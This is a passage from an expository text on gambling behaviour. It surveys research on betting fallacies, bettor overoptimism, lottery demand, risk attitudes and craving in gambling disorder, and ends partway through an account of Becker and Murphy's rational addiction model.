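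We can't tell which kind of player she is just from her bet on red, but Savage's theory suggests a test. We let her choose between $10 if the next spin is red and $10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls. The prize is the same either way, so her utility for money doesn't affect her choice, and she should choose the spin only if she thinks red has more than a 50% chance. The test works less well for football, because a fan may prefer to win her money by betting on her own team. Researchers who study real gamblers usually ask them what they expect instead.

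A coherent person also revises her probabilities as results come in. A false belief about the chance of winning should therefore weaken in someone who bets every week, unless she explains the results away.

### Fallacies at the roulette table

The belief that red is due is an example of the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one result makes a different result more likely, even though each result is independent of the last. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, describe a gambler who correctly estimates the chance of red at about 47%, then lowers that estimate after seeing five reds in a row. They add that only some people reliably reason this way.

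The usual explanation is that people expect a short series of spins to look like a long one, with red and black in their proper proportions. The proportions do settle down in the long run, but this doesn't require extra blacks to offset an early run of reds. After five reds, the next 1,000 spins will still contain about 474 reds on average. Red's average share of all 1,005 spins will then be 47.6%, close to the 47.4% expected without the early run.

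The *hot-hand belief* is about the player rather than the wheel. Someone who has won several bets thinks she is more likely to win the next one, whatever she bets on. She can believe this and also believe that black is due. Other gamblers believe the opposite, that each person has a limited stock of luck and a win uses some up. The *illusion of control* is the belief that one can influence a result that depends only on chance, for instance by throwing the dice oneself. It may be one source of the hot-hand belief.

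Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, looked for these beliefs in security videotapes of 904 spins at one roulette table in a casino in Reno, Nevada. The colour of the chips showed who had placed each bet. A believer in the gambler's fallacy should avoid numbers that have come up unusually often since she sat down, while a believer in the hot hand should place more bets after a win. The players' bets were consistent with biased beliefs, but individuals differed considerably. Sundali and Croson's earlier paper on the same tapes had found small but statistically significant biases among the players as a whole.

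Similar differences appear in blackjack. Sundali and Croson cite a 1985 study by Keren and Wagenaar of 47 players who varied their bets. Of these, 14 raised their bets after winning and lowered them after losing, while 11 did the reverse. A model that gave every gambler the same mistaken belief would be wrong about many of them.

The casino didn't allow the researchers to speak to the players, so they had to infer the players' beliefs from their bets. A player may place more bets after a win simply because she has more chips. And since every number has the same expected loss, a player who moves from 17 to 23 because she thinks 23 is due loses no more on average. The fallacy costs her money only if it makes her bet more or stay longer. It could well do that if she is losing, since believing that a win is due would give her a reason to chase her losses. But the tapes are better evidence of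 how people choose their numbers than of why they gamble.

### Sports bettors who expect to break even

False beliefs develop more easily in sports betting, where skill makes some difference. American sportsbooks, the firms that take the bets, kept about 9% of the money staked in 2023. A bettor who was good enough at spotting badly priced bets could still make a profit, and many fans have strong opinions about who will win.

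*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) reports a field experiment with 444 frequent bettors in the United States. The researchers recruited people through social media advertisements and accepted only those who bet at least once a week and had staked at least $100 in the previous 30 days. The median participant staked $153 a week. Participants linked their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers could see nearly all of their bets, and answered three surveys over two months.

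Each survey asked how much the person expected to win or lose per $100 staked over the next 30 days. On average, participants expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Their errors varied widely, with 10% of participants too optimistic by more than 20 cents per dollar and 9% too pessimistic.

Paying participants for accurate predictions made no difference to their answers, so they probably weren't boasting. They also seem to have understood the question, because when Brown and colleagues asked about past results in the same terms, participants remembered doing slightly worse than they had. The sample was better educated than American sports bettors in general and knew more about how gambling works, so the average bettor may be even more optimistic.

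People who bet on *parlays*, which are all-or-nothing combinations of predictions like the football tickets in Kampala, were the most optimistic. Suppose a $10 bet has an even chance of winning and returns $19.09, including the stake. The average return is about $9.55, a loss of 4.5%. If the bettor combines four such bets into a $10 parlay, she has a 1 in 16 chance of getting back about $133. The average return falls to $8.30, a loss of 17%, because the sportsbook takes its share on each prediction. Bettors can't tell this from the size of the prize alone. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that in the few states with separate figures, parlays account for 25 to 35% of the money staked but 60 to 75% of sportsbooks' revenue.

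Participants who bet a large share of their money on parlays overestimated their returns by about 18 cents per dollar more than those who bet little on them. They lost much more, but their predictions were hardly any lower. Long odds don't seem to explain the difference, because among bettors whose bets had similar odds, those who favoured parlays were still more optimistic, and the odds themselves had no separate effect. This suggests that overweighting of small probabilities isn't the whole explanation and that people find it hard to combine several probabilities into one. These results don't show whether parlays make people optimistic or optimistic people choose parlays.

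### Separating optimism from temptation

A bettor might stake too much because she overrates her chances or because she can't resist betting. Brown and colleagues measured the second problem with a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid $6 for every $10 cut from a person's average daily betting over 30 days, or 2 cents for each dollar not staked. Participants chose between the bonus and various fixed sums, which showed how much the bonus was worth to them.

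Someone who expects to bet exactly as much as she wants to should value the bonus at the money she would earn from it, minus the enjoyment she would give up by betting less. On average, that came to $15.72, but participants valued the bonus at $17.58. The extra $1.86 is what they would pay for the incentive to bet less. They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by $274, so they would pay about 0.7 cents per dollar of reduced betting.

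This method only detects temptation that people foresee. A person who didn't foresee it would underestimate how much she was going to bet, so the researchers also compared predicted stakes with actual ones. Participants slightly overestimated their betting, which suggests that they were not naive about it. On these figures, overoptimism was about ten times as large a problem as self-control. (A bettor can still predict her monthly total correctly and break her plans within a session, as the traders and players in the previous section did.)

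The figure for self-control probably doesn't apply to people with serious gambling problems. The participants' average score on a problem-gambling questionnaire was 2.9, compared with 6.8 in a national sample of weekly sports bettors, and the study was too small to examine severe cases. Even so, a fifth of participants said they bet too much.

Half of them also had to choose a weekly limit for each account, though they could set it at $9,999,999. The limits they chose would have reduced betting by only 3% on average, less than half the reduction needed to offset the temptation that the bonus had revealed. According to Stanford IFDM, people set such loose limits mainly because they didn't know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

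Brown and colleagues used their estimates to calculate a tax that would offset the costs bettors overlook. The best single rate was 4.97 cents per dollar staked, compared with about 2 cents in 2023, and it would reduce betting by about 30%. The rate is lower than the average error because the heaviest bettors, whose stakes count for most, were less optimistic than the rest. A separate rate for each person would bring twice the benefit, since a uniform tax also deters people who have made no mistake. If parlays themselves cause overoptimism, the best tax on them would be more than three times the tax on other bets. These figures assume that any betting not due to the two measured errors reflects what people really want.

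### What lottery buyers respond to

Skill doesn't affect the chance of winning a lottery, so beliefs about skill should matter less there. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied Powerball and Mega Millions, the two largest American draw games, and surveyed the public about lotteries in general.

In both games, the jackpot passes to the next draw if nobody wins it. Once we allow for the number of tickets sold, whether somebody wins is pure luck, so the size of the next jackpot is partly random. In California the second prize works in the same way. Both games also raised their ticket price from $1 to $2 during the period. This allowed Lockwood and colleagues, in their 2023 working paper, to compare three effects:

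- When the expected value of the jackpot rose by 10 cents per ticket, sales rose by about 18%.
- The response to the price increases implies that a 10-cent price cut would raise sales by about 5%.
- Changes in the second prize had no detectable effect on sales.

A buyer with a concave utility curve who weights prizes by their true probabilities would value 10 cents off the price at least as much as another 10 cents of expected jackpot. Actual buyers instead behaved as if the jackpot were far more likely than it is. The researchers' model gives the jackpot 221 times the weight that its probability of about 1 in 300 million would justify. The standard weighting formulas, including Tversky and Kahneman's, could not reproduce the difference between the two prizes.

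As with bets on longshots, a large weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the true chance of a prize is π and a buyer believes that it is π̃. If winning would add m to her utility, measured in dollars, her mistake makes the ticket seem worth

(π̃ − π) × m

more than it is. Another buyer may know the true chance and enjoy imagining the win so much that she values the ticket just as highly. The researchers also point out that news coverage and advertising concentrate on the jackpot, so many buyers may simply not know how large the second prize is.

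### How the lottery study arrived at 43%

Lockwood and colleagues used an April 2020 survey of 2,879 Americans to find out how much of the demand comes from error. They scored each person on six possible sources of bias: poor financial knowledge, statistical mistakes, self-control problems, overconfidence, wrong beliefs about the lottery's average payout, and exaggerated ideas of how happy the money would make them. Some of the statistics questions tested for the gambler's fallacy by asking for the chance of heads after various runs of coin tosses, and 29% of the answers were something other than 50%.

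The researchers then estimated how spending varied with these scores among people who were alike in other ways. They allowed for income, education and other personal characteristics, as well as attitudes to risk, how much fun people found the lottery, and how much they enjoyed thinking about winning. Finally, they calculated what each person would spend with unbiased scores:

predicted spending = (actual spending + 1) / e^b − 1

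Here b is the sum of the person's bias scores, each multiplied by its estimated effect on spending. For a woman who spends $15 a month and has a b of 0.5, predicted spending is 16/1.65 − 1, or about $8.70, which is 42% less. The predictions for everyone added up to 43% less than actual spending.

This is a prediction from a regression that compares different people. The study did not test whether people buy fewer tickets after becoming better at statistics. People with poor numeracy may also differ from others in ways that the survey missed, and the working paper states that its estimates are not causal effects. The 43% covers self-control problems as well as false beliefs. It also depends on defining an "unbiased" person as one who scores as well as the best people in the sample on financial knowledge and statistics.

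Lockwood and colleagues attribute the other 57%, which the measured biases do not explain, to motives such as anticipation and entertainment. This has some direct support, since adding the questions about risk, fun and thinking about winning more than doubled the share of the variation in spending that the regression explained, from 16% to 36%. But the 57% would also include the effect of any bias that the survey failed to measure.

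### Whether correcting the belief stops the betting

If a false belief is the only reason for a bet, correcting the belief should end the betting. Some sportsbooks already show customers their past wins and losses to help them make informed choices. Brown and colleagues tested the idea by showing a randomly chosen half of their participants how much they had really won or lost per $100 that year. Participants could then revise their predictions.

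Learning their actual past results did not make people less optimistic on average. Someone who learned that she had done 10 cents per dollar better than she remembered raised her prediction by about 0.9 cents, and bad news lowered predictions by a similarly small amount. For most participants the information was not bad news, because they already remembered their losses well enough, but they expected to do better in the future. Explaining away past results like this lets people keep a false belief despite experience, for instance by attributing losses to bad luck and wins to skill.

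Since the treatment failed to correct the belief, it can't show whether people would go on betting afterwards. The closest evidence is a hypothetical question, which asked participants how much less they would bet if they learned that they were 2% worse at making money from betting than they had thought. The average answer was a reduction roughly half as large as the 34% reduction that the Bet Less Bonus had produced. The study estimates that betting falls by about 11% for each extra cent of expected loss per dollar. If that rate held for larger changes, a bettor who discovered that she was losing 7.5 cents per dollar instead of breaking even would cut her betting by a little over half, and would still be betting a good deal. This is only a rough calculation, because it extrapolates from answers about small changes.

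Other evidence suggests that people would carry on betting. In the survey, 81% of participants said that betting made sport more fun to watch, while only 39% gave winning money on average as a reason. The 9% who were too pessimistic about their returns also bet frequently. Heimer and colleagues' reminder that no plan could change the average result didn't put people off either, though those bets were fair and the stakes were small.

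The belief explanation looks even weaker for lotteries. When Lockwood and colleagues asked what share of ticket money went back to players as prizes, the average answer was 29%. The true figure for all state lotteries is 60%, but people may have been thinking of Powerball and Mega Millions, where the expected prizes are worth only about 30% of the ticket price. Either way, they did not think the lottery was a good deal, and about two thirds expected to do no better or worse than the average player. The regression predicts that people would spend about 10% more on tickets if they knew the true payout, although this estimate became statistically uncertain once the researchers corrected for unreliable survey answers.

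## Risk attitudes, craving and enjoyment in gambling disorder

Gamblers generally know that the house always wins, yet people with gambling disorder still gamble to excess. Limbrick-Oldfield, Cherkasova and colleagues (2021), in *Gambling disorder is associated with reduced sensitivity to expected value*, call this a central paradox of gambling. The behaviour would be consistent with expected utility if people with the disorder had an unusually strong taste for risk, or if they enjoyed gambling enough to make up for the losses. Researchers have investigated both explanations, mostly by comparing small groups of patients with people who don't have the disorder (controls).

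### Probability weighting in patients

If the disorder were a taste for risk, patients should accept worse bets than controls when both know the odds. In 2013 Ligneul and colleagues tested this by finding the sure sum each person considered as good as a given gamble. *Problem Gambling ‘Fuelled on the Fly’* (Teal, Kusev and colleagues, 2021) reports that the controls overweighted small chances and underweighted larger ones, as cumulative prospect theory predicts. The problem gamblers were more attracted to the gambles than the controls were, whatever the chance of winning.

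To describe a difference of this kind, we need a weighting function with two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ sets how strongly the curve bends, and δ raises or lowers all of it. For an even chance, the formula reduces to δ/(δ + 1), whatever γ is. In Ligneul's study, the median δ was 0.74 for controls and 1.03 for gamblers. An even chance of winning therefore had a weight of about 0.43 for a typical control and 0.51 for a typical gambler.

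Members of the same team did not find this difference again. *Dopaminergic Drug Effects on Probability Weighting during Risky Decision Making* (Ojala, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared 16 male gamblers with 21 male controls. The men made hypothetical choices between sure sums and gambles, once after a placebo and once after a drug that blocks some of the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in responses to reward. After the placebo, the median δ for gains was 0.90 for gamblers and 0.99 for controls, which gives weights of 0.47 and 0.50.

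Ojala and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. The new gambles involved hundreds of euros, compared with €2 to €20 in the earlier study, and people tend to take more risks when little is at stake. The new controls may also have been unusually keen on risk, since a typical δ in other research is 0.77.

For losses, the gamblers differed from the controls under placebo. Their median δ was 0.42, compared with 1.08 for the controls, so an even chance of losing had a weight of only 0.30 for a typical gambler and 0.52 for a typical control. Someone who gives so little weight to losing would clearly be at risk in a casino. But the researchers had not predicted this difference, and it fell just short of statistical significance when they included the participants they had excluded for odd answers.

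According to Teal and colleagues' summary, Ring and colleagues found in 2018 that problem gamblers took more risks than controls when choosing between gains. Their probability weighting was also more distorted, so changes in the odds affected their choices less. There was no significant difference for losses. Ligneul, by contrast, found a general shift, and Ojala found no shift for gains.

*The relationship between executive functions, decision-making, and changes in symptoms* (Wirkus, Czernecka and colleagues, 2026) looked for a gradual relationship between symptoms and risk attitudes instead of comparing two groups. Among 54 German online sports bettors, most of them below the threshold for a diagnosis, the number of symptoms was not clearly linked to how much long odds reduced the value they placed on a prize. However, Wirkus and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which people with the disorder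 were less put off by long odds than others. There is probably some average difference, but single studies of this size don't detect it reliably.

### Loss aversion in patients

A person who hardly minds losing would also accept many bets that lose money on average. To measure how much people mind losing, researchers usually offer bets with an even chance of winning or losing, and assume that the value of money is proportional to the amount. Loss aversion, written λ, is the number of dollars a person must stand to win for each dollar she might lose before she will accept the bet. She would put $10 on red at roulette, where she has 18 chances to win and 20 to lose, only if her λ were below 0.9.

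Takeuchi, Kawada and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of Loss Aversion in Pathological Gambling*, estimated loss aversion (λ) for 31 male patients at a Japanese treatment facility and 26 male controls. The groups did not differ significantly (the median was 2.13 for patients and 3.74 for controls). On a scale from 0.5 to 10, the controls fell fairly evenly into the low, middle and high thirds (12, 7 and 7 men). Among the patients, 19 had low loss aversion, 11 had high loss aversion and only one was in between.

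Patients with low loss aversion reported more craving and sought more excitement in life, while those with high loss aversion were more anxious. This finding is tentative, because the researchers decided to compare thirds of the group after noticing the pattern, and the result was barely significant. If it is right, though, the average for the whole group describes almost none of the patients.

A man who strongly dislikes losing may still gamble for years. Takeuchi and colleagues suggest that loss aversion makes a loss hard to accept, which encourages a gambler to chase it. This can't be the whole explanation in Barberis's casino model, where loss aversion has no effect on a choice between losses. An anxious man may also gamble for reasons that have little to do with money.

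In *Loss, gain and choice difficulty in gambling patients* (Freinhofer, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2024), 23 patients and 20 controls accepted or refused 144 even-chance bets. The average λ was 0.93 for patients and 1.03 for controls, which was not a significant difference, and neither group was loss-averse. Someone with the patients' average λ would still narrowly refuse to bet on red at roulette.

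The two control groups differed from each other far more than either differed from the patients in its own study, probably because the studies offered different bets. Takeuchi and colleagues offered possible wins of between half and ten times the possible loss, while Freinhofer and colleagues drew wins and losses from the same range, €10 to €43. Teal and colleagues cite experiments in which Walasek and Stewart could produce loss aversion, no loss aversion or the reverse of loss aversion by changing the range of wins and losses that people saw. A λ measured in one of these tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict how a person would treat losses elsewhere.

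*Decision Making in Addictive Behaviors Based on Prospect Theory* (Cabedo-Peris, González-Sala and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies, eight of which included gamblers. It found that drug users were less loss-averse than other people, but it found no clear difference between pathological gamblers and people who did not gamble. Only two of the studies found lower loss aversion in gamblers, and one of those found it only in those who preferred games without strategy, such as gambling machines. This count is unreliable because the review treats the probability-weighting results of Ligneul and of Ojala as results about loss aversion. Its conclusion still agrees with the measurements above.

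The best hint of a link comes from Wirkus and colleagues' study of sports bettors, in which those with more symptoms were less loss-averse, as were those whose symptoms had increased over the previous 15 months or so. Neither result remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

### Choices that follow the odds less closely

Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues' experiment suggests that people with gambling disorder differ from controls in something other than their taste for risk. In the experiment, 48 people with gambling disorder and 35 controls chose between pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair offered a likely small prize, such as an 80% chance of two coins, and the other an unlikely larger one, such as a 20% chance of five. In a second version, participants stood to lose coins instead of winning them. Participants received a bonus based on their results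 in the task.

Both groups usually preferred the lottery with the better expected value, but the patients' choices followed it less closely. If a control picks the better of two lotteries 90% of the time, a patient who is a third less sensitive to the difference between them, on the logistic scale that such analyses use, would pick it about 81% of the time. The patient would more often take too much risk, but also more often take too little.

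The patients made less use of the prizes and especially the chances. Those with more severe problems and more mistaken beliefs about gambling were the least sensitive to expected value. After the researchers adjusted for alcohol, smoking, drug use and mood, the result held for gains but not for losses. In practice the effect was small, since the groups did not differ significantly in how many coins they ended up with or how often they chose the better lottery.

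This fits poorly with the idea that patients maximise utility but have an unusually curved utility function for money. Such a function would change which lotteries they preferred, but would not by itself make their preferences less consistent. Reduced sensitivity to expected value also does not explain why someone would gamble at all, because random mistakes should sometimes lead him to stay at home.

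### What laboratory choices may miss

The experiments by Takeuchi, Freinhofer and Ojala could have missed a real difference because they used hypothetical choices with no money at stake. Freinhofer and colleagues did so because they thought it unethical to expose patients to real gambling.

Many of the patients had also stopped gambling. Freinhofer's patients had last gambled a median of eight months earlier, and Takeuchi's had completed at least a month of treatment. Teal and colleagues describe a study by Giorgetta and colleagues in which patients who had been in treatment for over 18 months were more loss-averse than both controls and patients in their first six months. Treatment may make people more cautious, or cautious people may stay in treatment longer. Ojala and colleagues had to exclude one gambler who avoided almost all risk and told them he was afraid of losing control and relapsing.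 His disorder led him to make choices that would have suggested an extreme dislike of risk.

The tasks also leave out much of what happens in a casino. Ojala's participants never learned how their gambles turned out, so they had no losses to chase. Limbrick-Oldfield's participants did learn the results of their lotteries, and the patients paid less attention to expected value after winning nothing than after a win. The controls showed no such change, which was the right response because each lottery was independent of the last.

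Small samples are another problem. Limbrick-Oldfield, Mick and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Neural substrates of cue reactivity and craving in gambling disorder* that comparing two groups of 20 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. A study of that size could easily miss a modest difference in attitudes to risk.

On balance, a general taste for risk does not seem to distinguish most of these patients from other people. A man who loses money on slot machines may be quite unwilling to put his pension in a risky fund, especially if he is one of the anxious patients who want a possible win to be seven times the possible loss.

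### Decision utility and experienced utility

A man with ordinary attitudes to risk might still gamble away his savings because he loves to play. If we infer that he loves it from the fact that he keeps going back, we assume that the strength of his motive to play matches his enjoyment.

In 1997 Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, inferred from what they choose. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are decision utilities, since they represent only how a person trades off chances of different outcomes.

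Suppose an hour at a slot machine costs a man $30 on average. In his first year he would pay up to $40 for it, and he gets $40 worth of enjoyment. Five years later he would pay up to $80 but gets only $10 worth of enjoyment, $20 less than the hour costs him. Measuring his enjoyment by his willingness to pay would wrongly suggest that it had doubled. His choices could satisfy all the axioms in both years, so Claim C could hold throughout. The utility function could predict his behaviour perfectly and still be a wrong measure of his enjoyment.

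### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge developed a theory of drug addiction, *incentive sensitisation*, that could explain such a gap. Linnet (2014) describes it in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. Repeated use of a drug makes the brain's dopamine circuits oversensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a place or a piece of equipment. These cues then attract the person more and more strongly. Robinson and Berridge call this attraction "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not involve a conscious goal and can conflict with what the person believes is good for him. "Liking", the pleasure of taking the drug, stays the same or declines.

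Experiments on rats by Wyvell and Berridge show that craving can increase without an increase in enjoyment. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. In separate sessions, they received free food while a tone played. In the final test, the researchers played the tone but gave no food, so the rats' pressing could not depend on how much they enjoyed eating it. Rats that had received amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region involved in reward, pressed the lever more when they heard the tone than rats that had received salt water. But the drug did not change the rats' facial reactions to sugar, which indicate how much they like it. Judging the rats' pleasure by their lever presses would therefore have wrongly suggested that amphetamine increased it.

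Gambling differs from these cases because no drug enters the body. Linnet regards this as an advantage for research, since changes in the brain's response can't be chemical effects of a drug. To apply the theory to gambling, we must also assume that gambling can sensitise the same circuits without a drug.

### Dopamine and uncertain rewards

One reason to think that gambling might do this comes from an experiment that Fiorillo and colleagues published in 2003. As Linnet describes it, two monkeys saw stimuli that signalled a reward with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers recorded dopamine neurons at three stages:

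- Just after the stimulus appeared, the neurons responded more strongly when the reward was more likely.
- While the monkeys waited, the neurons showed a sustained response that was largest at 50%, smaller at 25 and 75%, and smallest when the result was certain.
- When a reward came, the response was larger if the reward had been less likely.

The last result fits a rule in which the response equals the reward received minus the reward predicted. If a reward of size 1 has an even chance, a win produces a response of 0.5 and a loss a response of −0.5, which cancel out on average. The sustained response during the wait does not cancel out, and follows the variance of the result, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of reward. This variance is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.19 for a 25% or 75% chance.

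For a prize of a given size, the variance is largest at an even chance, which a bet on red comes close to. A response of this kind could therefore help to explain the appeal of even-money bets, which is a problem for cumulative prospect theory. It would not necessarily favour them over long shots at the same stake, which have a much greater variance because their prizes are larger. Corrao and colleagues used the same variance to represent a football fan's enjoyment of suspense. We can't tell from the monkeys' neurons whether the response was pleasant, so the finding is compatible with both a taste for suspense and an attraction to gambling that brings no pleasure.

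Findings from two monkeys also may not apply to people gambling in a casino. Linnet and colleagues measured dopamine release in 18 people with gambling disorder and 16 controls during a card game in which players learn by trial and error which decks are best. Patients who chose well about half the time released more dopamine than patients whose choices were nearly all good or nearly all bad. The controls showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that uncertainty has a stronger effect on patients, but Linnet says that more research is needed to connect the sustained dopamine response with the disorder.

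### Anticipating a win and getting one

Linnet's review also compares patients' brain activity before and after a result. Van Holst and colleagues scanned 15 patients and 16 controls during a card-guessing game. While participants waited for a result, the patients' ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded more strongly than the controls' to the expected value of a win. Reuter and colleagues studied 12 patients and 12 controls, and found that the patients had weaker brain responses to winning, especially if their gambling problems were severe. Linnet concludes that patients respond more strongly while anticipating a result and less strongly to the result itself, which he considers consistent with increased wanting and reduced liking.

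This evidence is weaker for liking than for wanting. Van Holst and colleagues found no difference between patients and controls once the result was known. A weak response to a win may also be due to expectation, because under the rule above the response would be smaller in someone who had expected to win. The theory also connects dopamine with wanting, and in the rats amphetamine changed wanting without affecting liking, so it is hard to see how a reduced dopamine response could show that a win has become less enjoyable. Finally, the scans recorded blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of what dopamine neurons are doing.

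Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that some findings in drug users are also a problem for their theory. The theory predicts a sensitised dopamine system, but some studies found that people who had stopped using cocaine released less dopamine than others.

Stronger evidence of wanting comes from Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues' scans of 19 male patients and 19 male controls in London. Each man looked at pictures of bookmakers' shop-fronts and games that matched the patients' own habits, as well as neutral and sweet food pictures. After each set he rated his craving to gamble from 1 to 9. The patients craved gambling more after the gambling pictures than after the neutral pictures or a rest. Their brains also responded more than the controls' to the gambling pictures, particularly in the insula, a region connected with bodily urges. The stronger their craving, the stronger the response in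 the insula and the ventral striatum. The food pictures produced no difference between the groups.

The patients' stronger response was therefore specific to gambling, and perhaps to particular kinds of it, rather than to rewards in general. The researchers mention an earlier study in which pictures of lotteries raised craving only modestly in people who bet on horses. This could help explain why lottery tasks with pie charts and coins reveal so little.

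If a shop-front can set off a craving, a man's wish to gamble may depend on which street he takes home, even though his information and the possible outcomes are the same on either route. A single utility function for those outcomes can't represent his preferences on both routes unless it also includes the cue or his state of mind, as some economic models of addiction do. The experiment measured craving but not pleasure, so we don't know how much the men would have enjoyed a bet.

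### Gambling after treatment for Parkinson's disease

Some people with Parkinson's disease develop gambling problems after starting drugs that replace dopamine or imitate its effects. Ojala and colleagues report that the link is strongest for drugs that act on the D3 dopamine receptor. These cases matter because the change follows a medical treatment, rather than a discovery that gambling is fun or a new belief about the odds.

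However, we cannot tell from these cases what the drugs change. The drugs could make wins more enjoyable, make people want to gamble more without enjoying it more, or change how people weigh risks. Ojala and colleagues cite some studies in which dopamine seemed to raise the value of rewards, and others in which it made people more likely to gamble regardless of how much they could win. The second effect would look like a utility of gambling if we saw only people's choices.

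Their own experiment shows that dopamine can also affect probability weighting. Blocking dopamine receptors raised the median γ for gains from 0.58 to 0.69 across all participants. With δ at 1, this lowers the weight on a one in six chance from 0.28 to 0.25, which is closer to the true probability of 0.17. The drug affected gamblers and controls similarly, so this effect does not explain why only some people develop the disorder.

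If a pill causes a person to start gambling heavily, his persistence is still evidence of decision utility, but it is much weaker evidence that gambling is good for him or that he would choose to keep wanting to gamble.

### Near-misses and absorption

On a slot machine, a near-miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries on the line and a third just above it. In 2009 Luke Clark and colleagues reported that people found near-misses less pleasant than ordinary losses, yet had a stronger wish to keep playing after them. This happened only when players had chosen their own symbol. Few other experiments in people have found pleasure and the wish to continue moving in opposite directions.

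It is less clear that near-misses keep people playing. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch reviewed the research in 2020 and ran new experiments with pigeons and people, in which near-misses did not make play more persistent. A player may say she wants another spin but play no longer than others do. Clark's result is a reason not to treat the wish to play as a sign of pleasure, but it explains little about persistence on its own.

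Slot machines were the favourite form of gambling for 48% of the patients in Limbrick-Oldfield's lottery experiment. In her book *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes heavy machine gamblers in Las Vegas who played to stay in what they called the zone, a state of absorption in which their worries and sense of time faded. They used money mainly to keep playing. Staying in the zone is another reason to make hundreds of small bets.

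Absorption is not clearly a form of either wanting or liking. It differs from suspense, because an absorbed player may care little about any particular spin. She may find the state pleasant, or she may just be glad not to think about anything else. Asking her every minute how she felt would probably end the absorption we were trying to measure. Long sessions are good evidence that the state attracts her, but they don't show how it feels.

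### Expected fun, urgent desire and relief

Westerberg, Håkansson and Berglund (2025), in *The role of craving in gambling behavior*, asked 1,053 Swedish adults who had gambled in the past year about their craving. Three scales, each scored from 1 to 7, covered a strong and urgent desire to gamble, the intention to gamble for fun, and the expectation that gambling would relieve bad feelings. A screening questionnaire grouped participants by the severity of their gambling problems.

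| Average score | No problem (850 people) | At risk (119) | Problem gambling (42) | Probable disorder (42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent desire | 1.18 | 2.04 | 3.07 | 3.84 |
| Expected fun | 2.44 | 3.85 | 4.67 | 4.41 |
| Expected relief | 1.32 | 2.08 | 3.17 | 3.62 |

Desire and relief were higher in each more severe group. Expected fun rose too, but levelled off between problem gambling and probable disorder (the small fall there could easily be chance in groups of 42). This roughly fits incentive sensitisation, because desire is catching up with expected enjoyment. When Westerberg and colleagues allowed for personality, mood, age and sex, each extra point of desire doubled the odds of more severe gambling problems, and each extra point of expected fun raised them by about half. The effect of relief was no longer statistically significant.

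The same figures count against the stronger claim that people with the disorder have stopped enjoying gambling. Expected fun was still their highest score, nearly two points above that of people without a problem. A defender of the theory can reply that the survey compared different people at one time, so those who enjoyed gambling most may have been the most likely to develop a problem, and their enjoyment may have declined since.

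The survey also asked what people expected, which can be wrong. A gambler who remembers his best nights may predict more fun than he will have. To check this, researchers would need to ask the same people how they felt during play and compare their answers with their earlier predictions, ideally over several years as a gambling problem developed.

### Feeling better during play

Teal and colleagues argue that people feel better while they gamble. A gambler judges how he is doing by the latest result, which is usually a small loss or occasionally a win, so the large total he has already lost fades from his mind, along with the distress it causes. They propose this as an explanation and don't report measurements of gamblers' moods, so it is a rival to the hypothesis of wanting without liking but doesn't refute it. If they are right, a gambler who keeps playing probably does feel better while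 he plays, and his persistence is a fair guide to how he feels at the time but a poor guide to how he will see the evening the next morning.

The expected relief in the Swedish survey points the same way. People who scored higher on relief also tended to be more anxious and depressed, though Westerberg and colleagues could not tell whether bad moods led to gambling or resulted from it. Which came first affects what we can infer from people's choices. Suppose we rate a man's mood from −10 to 10. Before he has a problem, he is at 3 on an evening at home and at 4 in the casino, so he goes now and then. Some years later, his debts and quarrels have lowered his mood at home to −5, and the casino raises it to −1. The casino now improves his mood by four points instead of one, and he goes every night. Choices reveal only the difference between the options, so an observer would conclude that gambling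 had become much better for him, even though he now feels worse in the casino than he used to feel at home.

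## Economic models of compulsive gambling

Economists have extended utility theory by letting the value of gambling today depend on how much a person has gambled before. For example, a man whose gambling has made his evenings at home miserable has more reason to go to the casino than he had before he started. If such a model fits, even ruinous gambling could maximise utility. The hardest behaviour for it to explain is a gambler asking other people to stop him.

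### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claimed that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. They count gambling among the things to which some people become addicted. In their model, a person's utility u in any year depends on her gambling c, her other spending y, and a stock S left by her past gambling. In yearly steps, the stock changes as follows:

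S next year = (1 − d) × S this year + c this year

Here d is the share of the stock that wears off in a year. Within her budget, she chooses the plan that maximises

u(y₁, c₁, S₁) + q × u(y₂, c₂, S₂) + q² × u(y₃, c₃, S₃) + …

where q is the weight she gives to next year compared with this year. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock lowers her utility but makes gambling more attractive compared with not gambling.

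Take a woman who has never gambled and whose marriage has just ended. Going to the casino this year is worth $30 to her, after subtracting what she will lose there. By next year the crisis will be over, and the value of each option will depend on what she does now:

| | Gambles in year 2 | Stays away in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed away in year 1 | −$10 | $0 |
| Gambled in year 1 | −$20 | −$50 |

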